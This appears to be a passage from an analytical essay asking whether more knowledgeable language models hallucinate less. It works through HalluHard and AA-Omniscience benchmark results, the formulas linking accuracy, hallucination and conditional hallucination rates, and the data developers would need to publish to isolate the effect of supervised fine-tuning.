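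A cleaner experiment would start four runs from one model, with the same questions, reasoning format and number of updates. Two runs would use responses sampled once before training, and two would sample new responses throughout. In each pair, one run would use the binary reward and the other the ternary reward. All four would weight responses by their advantages, so that bad responses counted equally in each run. If the ternary reward worked as well on fixed responses as on new ones, comparing models that answered the same share of questions, the scoring would account for most of the improvement. A fifth run, using the ternary reward on another model's responses, would show whether it matters that the responses are the model's own.

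## Whether more knowledgeable models hallucinate less

A model has to guess or abstain only when it lacks an answer, and a model that knows more lacks answers less often. The tension between accuracy and hallucination might therefore fade as models learn more. Write $A$ for accuracy, $H$ for the hallucination rate and $C$ for the conditional hallucination rate. By definition,

$$H = (1-A)\,C.$$

If $C$ stays at 90% while accuracy rises from 40% to 70%, hallucination falls from 54% to 27%, even though the model still abstains on only 10% of the questions it doesn't answer correctly. At 97% accuracy, a model that never abstained would hallucinate on only 3% of questions. The argument mainly concerns questions that earlier models couldn't answer, and it holds only if $C$ doesn't rise enough to cancel the gain.

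### Fewer questions left to get wrong

Recent models make few errors on some older tests. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) notes that GPT-5-thinking with web search gets 95.1% of SimpleQA right, which is near the ceiling because about 3% of the benchmark is thought to be faulty. On LongFact, which asks for long answers about well-documented topics, GPT-5 models have a hallucination rate of around 1% without search.

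HalluHard is meant to be harder. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. Another language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. The tested model must cite sources for its factual claims.

An automatic judge splits the answers into claims and searches the web for each cited source, opening the full text where necessary. It checks whether the source exists as described and whether it supports the claim. If either check fails, the claim counts as a hallucination. Coding answers rarely cite anything, so the judge marks a whole coding response as hallucinated if it installs, imports or calls something that doesn't exist. To save money, Fan and colleagues used 100 opening questions in each subject except coding and checked up to five claims per response. On a sample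 of about 120 claims, the judge agreed with human annotators 97% of the time about whether the source was real and 88% about whether it supported the claim.

| Hallucination rate, no web search | GPT-5 nano | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 77.3% | 63.5% | 52.8% | 67.1% | 51.8% | 44.8% |
| Research | 96.9% | 92.6% | 91.1% | 92.9% | 87.3% | 84.0% |
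| Medical | 95.3% | 92.7% | 92.8% | 95.7% | 86.1% | 85.6% |
| Coding | 71.0% | 54.7% | 50.3% | 62.5% | 37.2% | 25.7% |
| Average | 85.1% | 75.9% | 71.8% | 79.5% | 65.6% | 60.0% |

The average hallucination rate falls at every step up in both model families. It also fell between generations, from 71.8% for GPT-5 to 58.8% for GPT-5.2, both with reasoning switched off. From GPT-5 mini to GPT-5, the drop came almost entirely from law and coding, and the medical rate didn't fall, although Fan and colleagues describe the reduction within the GPT-5 family as consistent across subjects.

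These rates are high partly because a true statement counts as a hallucination if the cited source doesn't support it. On research questions, Claude Opus 4.5 cited a faulty reference for 38.6% of its claims, and 83.9% of its claims lacked support in the source. With web search, those figures dropped to 7.0% and 29.5%. Opus's average hallucination rate across all four subjects fell from 60.0% to 30.2%, so access to the facts greatly reduces hallucination but doesn't eliminate it.

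HalluHard provides little evidence about abstention. Outside coding, its hallucination rate is a share of the claims a model makes, so a model that declines to answer contributes fewer claims. The results are good evidence that stronger models' claims are more often supported, but not that stronger models are better at declining when they lack an answer.

### Subjects a model half knows

Fan and colleagues tested abstention separately with 350 short questions. Some were about invented artworks and research papers. Others used the same wording but asked about real, obscure ones, such as works by lesser-known artists in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations. The models tended to decline questions about invented items and guess about obscure real ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that obscure items leave some trace in the training text, which gives the model a chance of guessing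 right.

If so, a model could hallucinate more for a while as it learns more. Suppose a model answers correctly about every subject it knows well, answers about every subject it half knows but is right only half the time, and declines to answer about unfamiliar subjects. Here are invented results for such a model on 1,000 subjects, before and after further pretraining.

| | Well known | Half known | Unfamiliar | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
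|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 300 | 200 | 500 | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| After | 450 | 350 | 200 | 625 | 175 | 200 |

Accuracy rises from 40% to 62.5% and hallucination from 10% to 17.5%, although the model follows the same rule throughout. If people kept asking about the same 1,000 subjects, hallucination would fall again once the half-known subjects became well known. Fan and colleagues doubt that obscure facts will ever run out, because new ones keep appearing. People may also ask a better model harder questions.

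How often a model declines to answer depends on more than its knowledge. GPT-5.2 abstained considerably more with reasoning on than off, especially on the obscure real items, while DeepSeek's models tended to abstain less with reasoning on. Better recall through reasoning can't explain the GPT-5.2 result, because it would turn wrong answers into right ones, not abstentions.

### Accuracy and abstention on AA-Omniscience

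AA-Omniscience, the benchmark that reports the conditional rate, provides the main evidence against the optimistic view. Jackson and colleagues had an automated system write questions from authoritative sources on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities. Each question has a short, exact answer, such as a date, a name or a number. The system revised or discarded ambiguous questions, and trials on models from many companies ensured the rest were hard enough. Models answer without search tools, and the prompt invites them to abstain.

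These are some of the results from the November 2025 launch. The last column is the conditional rate multiplied by the share of questions not answered correctly. For Claude 4.1 Opus, both rates are calculated from its accuracy and its Index score of 4.8.

| Model | Accuracy | Conditional hallucination rate | Wrong answers, share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% |
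| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 49% | 31% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% |

GPT-5 and Grok 4 were equally accurate, but GPT-5 gave 10 more wrong answers per 100 questions. Haiku gave less than half as many correct answers as GPT-5 and less than half as many wrong ones. Artificial Analysis (2025) suggested that Grok 4's accuracy might be partly due to its size, which Elon Musk had put at 3 trillion parameters. It attributed Anthropic's lead on the Index to low hallucination. Larger models may therefore know more without being more likely to decline questions they can't answer.

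HalluHard ranks two of these models in the opposite order, with Haiku hallucinating more than GPT-5. This is probably largely because the two benchmarks count different things. Among AA-Omniscience answers graded either right or wrong, about 58% of Haiku's and 56% of GPT-5's were wrong. Haiku was therefore no more reliable when it answered, and it made fewer errors only because it answered much less often. HalluHard's scoring doesn't reward abstaining.

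Later releases include pairs of models with nearly the same accuracy. In Artificial Analysis' results from March 2026, Gemini 3 Pro had an accuracy of 56% and an Index score of 16, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had 55% and 33. The Index is accuracy minus the share of wrong answers, so Gemini 3 Pro got 40% of all questions wrong and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 22% wrong. Their conditional rates were about 91% and 49%.

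OpenAI's models changed in a similar way. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the conditional rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by 4 points. If accuracy went from 58% to 62%, wrong answers fell from 38.6% of all questions to 19.4%. Had the conditional rate stayed at 92%, they would have fallen only to 35.0%. Knowing more would therefore account for about 4 points of the 19-point drop, and guessing less often for the other 15.

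### The leading models in late 2026

The current version of the benchmark has 3,000 questions. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company dropped the easiest questions, removed the 600 it had published, added new questions and changed the grading model, so scores can't be compared with those from the original version.

At the start of November 2026, Artificial Analysis listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 as the most accurate model and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon as having the highest Net Score. Artificial Analysis's summary gives two figures for each model, and the other two can be calculated from the formulas.

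| Model | Accuracy | Wrong answers, share of all questions | Conditional hallucination rate | Net Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 68% | 22% | 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 59% | 5% | 11% | 54 |

Fable answers about 9 more questions in 100 correctly but gives more than four times as many wrong answers. It hallucinates more by either definition, so greater knowledge doesn't guarantee less hallucination when two developers train their models differently. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest conditional rate of all, at 4%.

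A very low conditional rate doesn't require much knowledge either. In September, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate, 1%, on Jackson and colleagues' leaderboard for the original version of the benchmark. It must have declined nearly every question it couldn't answer, and a model that small presumably couldn't answer most of the questions.

AA-Omniscience is a poor test of whether the problem is getting smaller for ordinary users, though. Its makers select questions that current models find hard and remove those that models have learned to answer, so $1-A$ stays large however much models learn. The benchmark is better suited to measuring how a model behaves at the limits of its knowledge than how often a typical user's questions reach those limits.

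### How the definition changes the ranking

Results from the original version of AA-Omniscience for two Anthropic models released about a year apart show why the choice of rate matters.

| Model | Accuracy | Index | Wrong answers, share of all questions | Conditional hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus, November 2025 | 36% | 4.8 | 31% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | 67% | 43 | 24% | 73% |

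Fable hallucinates less as a share of all questions and more as a share of those it doesn't get right. The first result supports the optimistic view, since the model that knows more gives fewer wrong answers in total. (The March 2026 leaderboard gave Claude 4.1 Opus a conditional rate of 0%. That is probably a data error, because 36% accuracy with no wrong answers would have put it at the top of the Index.)

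The higher conditional rate doesn't necessarily mean that Fable guesses more readily. Abstentions and partial answers fell from 33% of questions to 9%, and Fable may now know the answers to many of those questions. When a model learns the answer to a question it used to decline, its conditional rate rises, because the number of wrong answers stays the same while the denominator shrinks.

Because of this, a correct answer can slightly lower a model's score on Artificial Analysis' overall Intelligence Index, which gives accuracy a weight of 10% and one minus the conditional rate a weight of 5%. With Fable's November figures, those two components contribute $10 \times 0.68 + 5 \times (1 - 0.22/0.32) = 8.36$ points. If the model correctly answered one more question in every 100 instead of declining it, they would contribute $10 \times 0.69 + 5 \times (1 - 0.22/0.31) = 8.35$. The Index does reward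 abstention, as Kalai and colleagues want leaderboards to do, but here it rewards abstaining slightly more than answering correctly.

Some people also mistake the conditional rate for a share of all answers. Live in the Future's *GPT-5.5 Tops Every AI Benchmark. It Also Hallucinates More Than Any Competitor* reports a rate of 86% for GPT-5.5 and "1.51" false answers for every correct one. The second figure appears to be 86 divided by 57, the model's accuracy, although the two percentages have different denominators. In Artificial Analysis' April 2026 results, GPT-5.5 had 57% accuracy and an Index score of 20, so it got 37% of questions wrong. That is 86% of the questions it didn't get right, but about 0.65 wrong answers for every correct one.

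### Results from each stage of training

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of SFT. Fable, Carbon and the others are finished products whose developers have disclosed little about most stages of their training, so Gemini 3.1 Pro's extra caution could have come from any stage. The comparisons show that accuracy and abstention can vary separately, as Zhou and colleagues' older models and the SimpleQA results also suggested, but they don't show which stage of training is responsible.

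The Jais Team's *Jais 3* (2026) presents six Arabic-centred models, from 0.9 billion to 375 billion parameters, and reports far fewer hallucinations than in open models of similar size. That result also describes finished models, but the team has released a copy of every model after each training stage: further pretraining on Arabic and English text, SFT, a form of preference training, and reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards. Other researchers can therefore test each model immediately before and after SFT, and see whether SFT's effect on hallucination shrinks as models get larger.

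Two features of Jais 3 complicate such a test. Each model started from a model in another open family, K2 Horizon, that had already gone through SFT and reinforcement learning. Even the copy taken before Jais 3's own SFT may therefore have learned when to decline to answer. The team has also published its data recipes but only samples of the data, so outsiders can't count how many target answers were abstentions.

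To show what SFT does, developers would need to put the same questions to the model after every stage and publish four things:

- The shares of right, partial and wrong answers and of abstentions, out of all questions.
- The outcome for each question, so that readers can tell a forgotten fact from a question the model used to decline.
- Accuracy when the prompt forbids abstaining, which separates what the model can produce from its willingness to answer.
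- The number of SFT targets that decline to answer, and an estimate of how many of the others state facts the model didn't know.

They would need to do this for models of several sizes trained on the same data. If SFT left every size with the same conditional rate, larger models would hallucinate less only because they had fewer questions they could get wrong. If the conditional rate after SFT fell as models grew, greater knowledge would also be helping them decline questions they can't answer. If it rose with size, larger models might be guessing more about subjects they half know, or they might have learned the answers to questions that smaller models decline. Comparing the models' results on each question would distinguish between these two explanations.
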